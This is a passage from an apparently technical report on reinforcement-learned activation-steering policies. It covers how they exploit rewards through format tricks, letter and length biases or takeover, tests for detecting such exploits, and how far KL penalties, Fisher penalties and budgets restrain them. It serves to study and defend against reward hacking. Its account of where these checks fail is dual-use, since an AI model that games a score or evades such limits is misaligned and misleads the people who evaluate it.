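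Evolution changed the circuits, whereas an intervention policy leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The cases are still relevant because the search could use any physical effect that influenced the score, including effects missing from the designers' description of the hardware. In a neural network, the comparable effects are unmapped responses to unusual activations rather than radio signals that can be amplified.

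### Gibberish prompts and abnormal opponents

*RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to choose the tokens of a prompt for language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. The tasks were classifying text from a few examples and changing its style. The best prompts made no sense to human readers, but they worked well and often transferred to other language models. Searching over prompts can therefore put a language model into useful states that ordinary writing would rarely produce, without editing its activations. The transfer suggests that these prompts relied on something the models have in common. As with Thompson's circuit, this was not reward hacking if the tasks' scores reflected what the designers wanted.

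*Adversarial Policies* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat an already trained "victim" in two-player contests between simulated robots. The opponent influenced the victim's activations through what the victim observed, which included the position of the opponent's body. Victims were more vulnerable in environments with more dimensions.

To check how unusual the victim's activations were, the experimenters fitted a mixture of 20 normal distributions to its activations during games against an ordinary opponent. Such a mixture works like the elliptical measure but allows several clusters. Activations during games against the adversarial opponent were much less likely under this mixture. This experiment is the closest parallel to an intervention policy, because a trained agent earned reward while driving another network into abnormal states. However, the measurement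 does not prove that the abnormal activations caused the losses. The opponent was also trained to make the victim fail, whereas an intervention policy is usually rewarded when the base model performs well.

### Unusual and harmless, ordinary and harmful

A model can be in an unusual state without being exploited. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments, activation along the task-badness direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual stream's length before the model cheated, then dropped to 0.8% by the end of those runs. Steering at −0.25 subtracts 25 percentage points, which takes the value to around −20%, far below any of those averages. At that strength the model could still recognise the contradictory tests, and none of its scores on four general benchmarks changed by more than two points. Steering at −0.25 was useful despite producing a highly unusual value, so the unusual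 value alone does not explain the damage at −0.5.

Xu and colleagues include a gradual loss of validity in their account of steering because they assume that later layers become less reliable as an activation moves further from its natural region. This assumption is reasonable for large edits in one direction, but it is not enough to determine which smaller edits are safe. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. The gains disappeared or became losses when they steered in the opposite direction, so the effect depended on what the edit represented and not just on its size.

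Restricting a policy to natural feature values would not prevent every hack. A feature for medicines is zero in most text, but setting it to zero on a medical question could suppress knowledge that the user needs. A small push towards "unknown" can also exploit a benchmark while keeping each feature within its usual range.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are at steering strengths where the output shows no signs of breaking down. They steered three language models towards or away from behaviours such as conciseness, and had another model rate the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The side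 effects were often hard to guess. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

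## How to detect an exploit and how far limits on the policy help

Side effects are hard to guess, so an operator has to experiment on the trained policy to learn why a score rose. In most of the useful experiments, the operator replaces all or part of the policy with something simpler and measures how much of the gain remains.

### Six tests, from cheap to expensive

Format repair needs only one more run of the unedited model, in which the operator restricts its output to valid letters, fixes the program that reads the answers, or types the opening word for the model. Repairs like these reproduced about nine tenths of one MMLU gain and three quarters of the "To" vector's gain. The operator should also apply the repair to the edited model, because good formatting and good answers may call for different edits. Cho and colleagues found that the best layer for edits of fixed strength changed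 once they allowed only valid letters. This test detects only format exploits that the operator thinks to repair.

A comparison with random edits of equal size is nearly as easy to run. Size should be measured by the KL divergence an edit causes in the output, since a random vector of the same length often has very little effect. In the football simulator, Poupart and colleagues compared their passing vector with random edits that had almost the same KL. The team completed 5.6 passes per match with random edits, about as many as with no edits, so disturbance alone does not explain the vector's large increase. The comparison detects scores that rise whenever something disturbs the model, as may have happened on HarmBench, but it misses targeted exploits. For example, an edit that promotes the letter A will easily beat random edits on a test whose answer is usually A.

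The operator can replace the policy with its average edit by recording its edits, then scoring the model with their mean added at every token. If the score barely changes, the policy is close to a constant vector, which largely rules out takeover but not other exploits. A drop in the score is harder to interpret. For example, a policy that adds v on half of the prompts and subtracts it on the other half makes only two distinct edits, but they average to zero. Grouping similar edits before averaging would reveal the two edits.

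Ferrao and colleagues ran a similar test with FSRL. Their best fixed vector lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58. But they computed the vector from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which a simple classifier could barely tell apart at that layer (54.75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%). The adapter steered a small group of features far more often than the rest, so using its average edit as the fixed vector might have worked much better.

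Measuring abilities outside the reward takes more work, because someone has to choose other benchmarks and run them all with the same policy. Close variants of the rewarded task, such as the same questions without answer options, reveal benchmark quirks, while distant tasks reveal damage and suppressed abilities. General quality scores are a weak substitute for these tests. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* measures coherence as the similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the response, and diversity as the absence of repeated phrases. The paper acknowledges that neither measure can rule out reward exploitation.

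If the policy edits labelled features, the operator can switch off one group at a time to see which ones the policy relies on. This test revealed FSRL's reliance on formatting. But it may understate a group's importance, because groups can substitute for each other. In FSRL's 9B version, switching off alignment and style edits together raised the loss by 1.64, while the increases from switching off each alone add up to 0.96. The test also depends on the labels. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort their features at a cost of about $20, but wrong labels can hide an exploit.

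The most demanding test checks for takeover by applying the policy to a model that lacks the skill. A rough version replays the edits on a blank question. A better one fine-tunes a copy of the base model until it can no longer do the task, then runs the policy on that copy with the real questions. Any correct answers must then come from the policy, because the activations contain no answer for it to use. Wrong answers are weaker evidence against takeover, because fine-tuning may have changed what the activations represent and so broken the edits. The operator can check for this by taking an edit that makes the original model answer B and applying it to the copy. If the copy doesn't answer B, the test is uninformative.

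### The battery applied to an invented policy

Suppose a policy raises accuracy on 2,000 four-option questions about medicine from 52% to 64%. The operator obtains these results:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.0% |
| Policy | 64.0% |
| Unedited, valid letters only | 57.0% |
| Policy, valid letters only | 64.0% |
| Random edits with the same KL | 52.5% |
| Average edit | 59.5% |
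| Policy without features for quantities and comparisons | 59.5% |
| Policy's edits replayed on a blank question | 36.0% |
| Same questions without options, unedited | 41.0% |
| Same questions without options, policy | 41.0% |
| School maths, unedited | 70.0% |
| School maths, policy | 66.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the random edits had no measurable effect. Valid letters account for 5 of the 12 points. The average edit keeps 7.5 points, which suggests that another 2.5 come from an effect that is the same on every question. The remaining 4.5 points depend on edits that vary with the question, and these points disappear without the features for quantities and comparisons.

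In the replay, the edits produce the correct letter 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they carry some information about the answer. That information might come from medical knowledge in the policy, from what the base model has already computed, or from a cue in the options. The lack of any gain on free answers suggests a cue.

The operator now rewrites the options to equal length. The policy's accuracy falls to 59.5% and the replay's to 26%, so the policy had been favouring the longest option. Shuffling the options as well lowers the policy's accuracy to 57%, so the constant habit was a preference for certain letters. None of the 12 points came from better medical knowledge, and the policy made the model worse at school maths. If the operator had only repaired the format, they would have credited the policy with a 7-point gain in medical knowledge.

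If designers keep retraining the policy until no test detects an exploit, they are in effect optimizing it to pass those tests. They should keep at least one test that they don't use to decide whether to retrain.

An operator with thousands of outputs to check may want an automatic detector. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tested detectors on code generation tasks where the model could edit its tests. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a hacking run above an honest run on the same problem. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, detectors trained on the outcomes of runs scored 0.45 to 0.70, while those trained on labels of what the model did scored 0.84 to 0.995. Some of these detectors read activations, which an intervention policy would alter, so their accuracy may not carry over to an edited model.

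### What a KL penalty does to an exploit

Designers can also limit the policy during training, most often by subtracting λ times the KL divergence from the reward. Let π(y) be the probability of output y without edits and q(y) its probability with them. The objective is

average of R(y) under q − λ KL(q ‖ π)

Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from output z to output y. Per unit moved, the reward changes by R(y) − R(z), and the penalty changes by

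λ [log(q(y)/π(y)) − log(q(z)/π(z))]

At the optimum the two changes are equal, or a further move would raise the objective. Rearranging gives

q(y)/q(z) = (π(y)/π(z)) × exp((R(y) − R(z))/λ)

and, because this holds for every pair of outputs,

q(y) ∝ π(y) exp(R(y)/λ)

The penalty therefore sets a price for an exploit without removing it. Suppose the base model produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and the exploit earns 1 more than anything else. Its odds at the optimum are 10⁻⁶ × exp(1/λ):

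| λ | Odds of the exploit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Halving the KL penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare failure into nearly the only behaviour. If the exploit has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, producing it every time has a KL of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. The penalty is then 1.38 at λ = 0.1, which exceeds the extra reward of 1, but only 0.69 at λ = 0.05. Rarity gives limited protection because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the exploit is. An exploit a thousand times rarer is still produced half the time at λ = 0.048.

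The best argument for the penalty is that honest improvements are often much more common than exploits. Suppose the base model also gives a better answer 1% of the time, and that answer earns 0.5 more than an ordinary one. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 59% of the time and the exploit 0.9%. At λ = 0.05, the better answer falls to 31% and the exploit rises to 69%. A well-chosen λ can therefore favour the honest answer, but designers would need to know the exploit's probability and reward to choose one reliably.

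The KL penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is for the base model, so a common exploit incurs only a small penalty. For example, raising the probability of answering A from 25% to 45% has a KL of only 0.09. The penalty therefore offers little protection against small shifts towards a letter, a refusal or "unknown".

The formula describes the best distribution when any distribution is possible, but edits can produce only some distributions. Training may also never sample a one-in-a-million output. With 100,000 samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. But if outputs partway to the exploit earn partial reward, training can make the exploit more common step by step.

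### Penalising the effect of an edit

Calculating the KL of whole outputs is difficult, and the length of an edit is a poor replacement, because edits of equal length can have very different effects. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* derives a penalty for edits made just before the output matrix W. For a small edit u at one token,

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here p contains the unedited token probabilities, and F is the Fisher information matrix. uᵀFu is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by 1 gives zero variance, so the estimated KL is zero, which is correct because softmax gives the same probabilities. Raising only the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 1 gives a variance of 0.25. The estimated KL is half that, 0.125, which is close to the true value of 0.111.

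For large edits, the Fisher estimate of the KL can be far too low. If an edit raises the logit of a one-in-a-million token by 20 and leaves the others alone, the estimate is ½ × 400 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0002. But the token now has a probability of 99.8%, and the true KL is about 13.8. An edit that strong would usually move many other logits too, and so incur a larger penalty. Still, a Fisher penalty may be weakest against edits that push the model towards text the base model almost never writes.

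The paper's method, MISVO, searches for new edits on every prompt. It samples 16 or 32 responses, updates the edits with REINFORCE and the Fisher penalty, repeats this 16 or 32 times, and returns the response with the highest reward. The comparison is with best-of-N, which draws the same number of responses from the unedited model and keeps the best one. A reward model supplied the scores for 500 open-ended prompts:

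| Base model | Reward, best-of-N | Reward, MISVO | Coherence, best-of-N | Coherence, MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.29 | 0.671 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.56 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 10.80 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.25 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

On programming problems scored by unit tests, MISVO raised the pass rate of two smaller models by 3.6 and 2.2 points and tied with best-of-N on Llama 3 8B. AISP, an earlier method of searching for edits, beat MISVO only on the open-ended prompts with Llama 3 8B, where its reward was 11.07.

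A separate test on 100 prompts with the smallest model measured the KL, added up over all tokens of a response:

| Method | Reward | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the edit's length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |

The Fisher penalty cut the KL by 71% without lowering the reward. The reward was slightly higher than without a penalty, but rewards varied by about 3 points between prompts, so the difference may be chance. The length penalty kept the model very close to its original behaviour but did worse than best-of-N.

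A KL of 47.5 is small for edits of this kind but large for a safeguard, because a model can go from producing an exploit one time in a million to producing it every time with a KL of only 13.8. The experimenters also measured the KL on text written by the unedited model, so it leaves out differences that build up as the edited model continues its own text. On the open-ended prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so the higher rewards could partly come from exploiting that model, even if coherence stayed stable.

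### Setting an edit's strength from a KL budget

Poupart and colleagues use the same approximation to choose how strongly to apply a finished vector v. Its KL is about ½α²vᵀFv, where F now describes how the activation affects the policy's actions. Setting this equal to a budget ε gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

With vᵀFv = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the strength α is 0.5. A budget four times as large doubles it.

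In the grid with two routes, a budget of 0.1 produced a measured KL of 0.097 for Policy Gradient Steering. Calibration was less reliable for LoRA, which averaged a KL of 0.138 with a standard deviation of 0.097, because one of its directions had a vᵀFv near zero. If that value is 0.0001, the formula gives a strength α of about 45. A direction that seems harmless when edits are small is therefore used for a very large edit, which could activate a hidden pathway. Measuring the KL again at the chosen α, and reducing α if the KL is too high, would catch this on the inputs tested.

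Budgets for separate edits also do not limit their combined effect. Poupart and colleagues fitted three vectors to a chess policy, one for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), with a KL budget of 0.1 per vector. With all three active, the KL was 0.69. In the approximation, the KL grows with the square of the edit's size, so three unrelated vectors would give 0.3 and three identical ones 0.9. The combination was useful here because it roughly doubled the average gain in the log-probability of the right move. But a policy that edits several layers needs a budget for all of them together.

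### A limit holds only where someone measures it

A KL budget usually limits the average over training prompts, so a policy can stay within it while changing the output greatly on a few prompts. For example, a policy with a KL of 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1. The budget limits changes even less on prompts outside the training set. Suppose a policy trained on maths prompts makes an edit that grows with the activation of a feature for medicines. If no maths prompt activates that feature, the measured KL is zero, however much the edit changes medical answers.

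Poupart and colleagues fitted a vector on football matches against one opponent, where its KL was 0.102. The KL rose to 0.126 when the team played against a copy of itself. That increase is modest, but the game and the players' controls were the same in both situations. Moving a language model from school maths to medical advice is a much larger change.

Designers can measure KL on a wide range of prompts and report the highest values as well as the average. They can also enforce a cap on every prompt while the model runs, by comparing the edited and unedited token probabilities and shrinking the edit whenever the KL is too high. This requires a second pass through the layers after the edit, which takes little compute if the edit is just before the output and much more if it is at an early layer. A cap of 0.1 per token still allows the shift towards A, and a total KL of 50 over 500 tokens.

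### Limits on the form of the edits

Other limits restrict what kind of edit the policy can make. They address different strategies:

| Limit | Makes harder | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or cap | Outputs that are very rare for the base model | Small shifts towards a letter, a refusal or "unknown" |
| Sparse edits | Changes too complex to inspect | A large edit to a single feature |
| Few editable features | Takeover with many possible answers | Any exploit that the permitted features can produce |
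| Edits held over many steps | Dictating long text token by token | Constant edits and short answers |
| Actions learned before reward | Abnormal internal states | Ordinary behaviour in the wrong place |

The case for sparsity is that people can inspect a few edits more easily than thousands, and that most edits may be unnecessary. An earlier version of FSRL that learned which features to edit reached a loss of 2.60 while changing 0.55% of features per token. Keeping a fixed share of the largest edits did no better than 2.69, at 1.60%. But sparsity did not preserve the model's maths ability. The final 2B adapter was sparser than the earlier version and did much worse on GSM8K, though it also used a different sparse autoencoder. A third version used the same autoencoder as the earlier one but changed 930 features per token instead of 360, and scored 30.40 on GSM8K compared with 44.05, though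 it also could not suppress features. Limiting the number of features the policy can edit does not limit how much it can change each one.

There is better evidence for restricting the policy to a small set of features. This restriction preserved far more of the drones' flying skills, and Cho and colleagues found that even randomly chosen edits did less harm on ambiguous BBQ questions when they came from a restricted set (60.16% accuracy compared with 58.36%). However, FSRL learned other damaging edits after losing its style features, and the Steerer could promote a particular move with only 20 features. Designers who select features by their correlation with the reward may also select the ones an exploit depends on.

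Restricting a policy to a few parameters does not limit it much by itself. In the chess experiments, three vectors totaling 192 numbers, each used separately at the network's earliest block, raised the log-probability of the right move by an average of 0.417. With the same KL budget, fine-tuning one set of weights in each of the network's six blocks gained 0.382 and changed 663,552 numbers across the three tactics. The location mattered far more, since vectors at the latest block gained only 0.152. Moving edits to a less effective layer would presumably weaken genuine improvements as well as exploits.

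Holding each edit over many steps reduces how much information the policy can send. A policy that picks a new feature at every token, at up to 14 bits each, can send up to 2,800 bits over 200 tokens. Holding each choice for 20 tokens lowers the maximum to 140 bits, which is too few to dictate a long solution but ample for a multiple-choice answer. Internal RL also learned far better with long edits than with a new one at every step, but long edits could help a policy learn an exploit in the same way. The limit also allows a constant edit, which already accounts for several known shortcuts.

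Designers can also let the policy choose only among actions that a separate system learned before any reward was available. The systems that direct animated characters and simulated ants both worked this way, and their edits mostly produced sensible movements. FSRL's sparse autoencoder had also learned its features without any reward, yet the adapter used them to produce garbled text. The autoencoder didn't limit how strongly the adapter could apply the features or which ones it could combine, whereas the animated characters' controller could send only vectors of the length used in earlier training. Learning the actions first therefore seems to help mainly when the policy must also stay within the range covered by that earlier training. Even then, a policy could learn to choose "unknown" on every ambiguous question, since the base model often gives that answer without edits.
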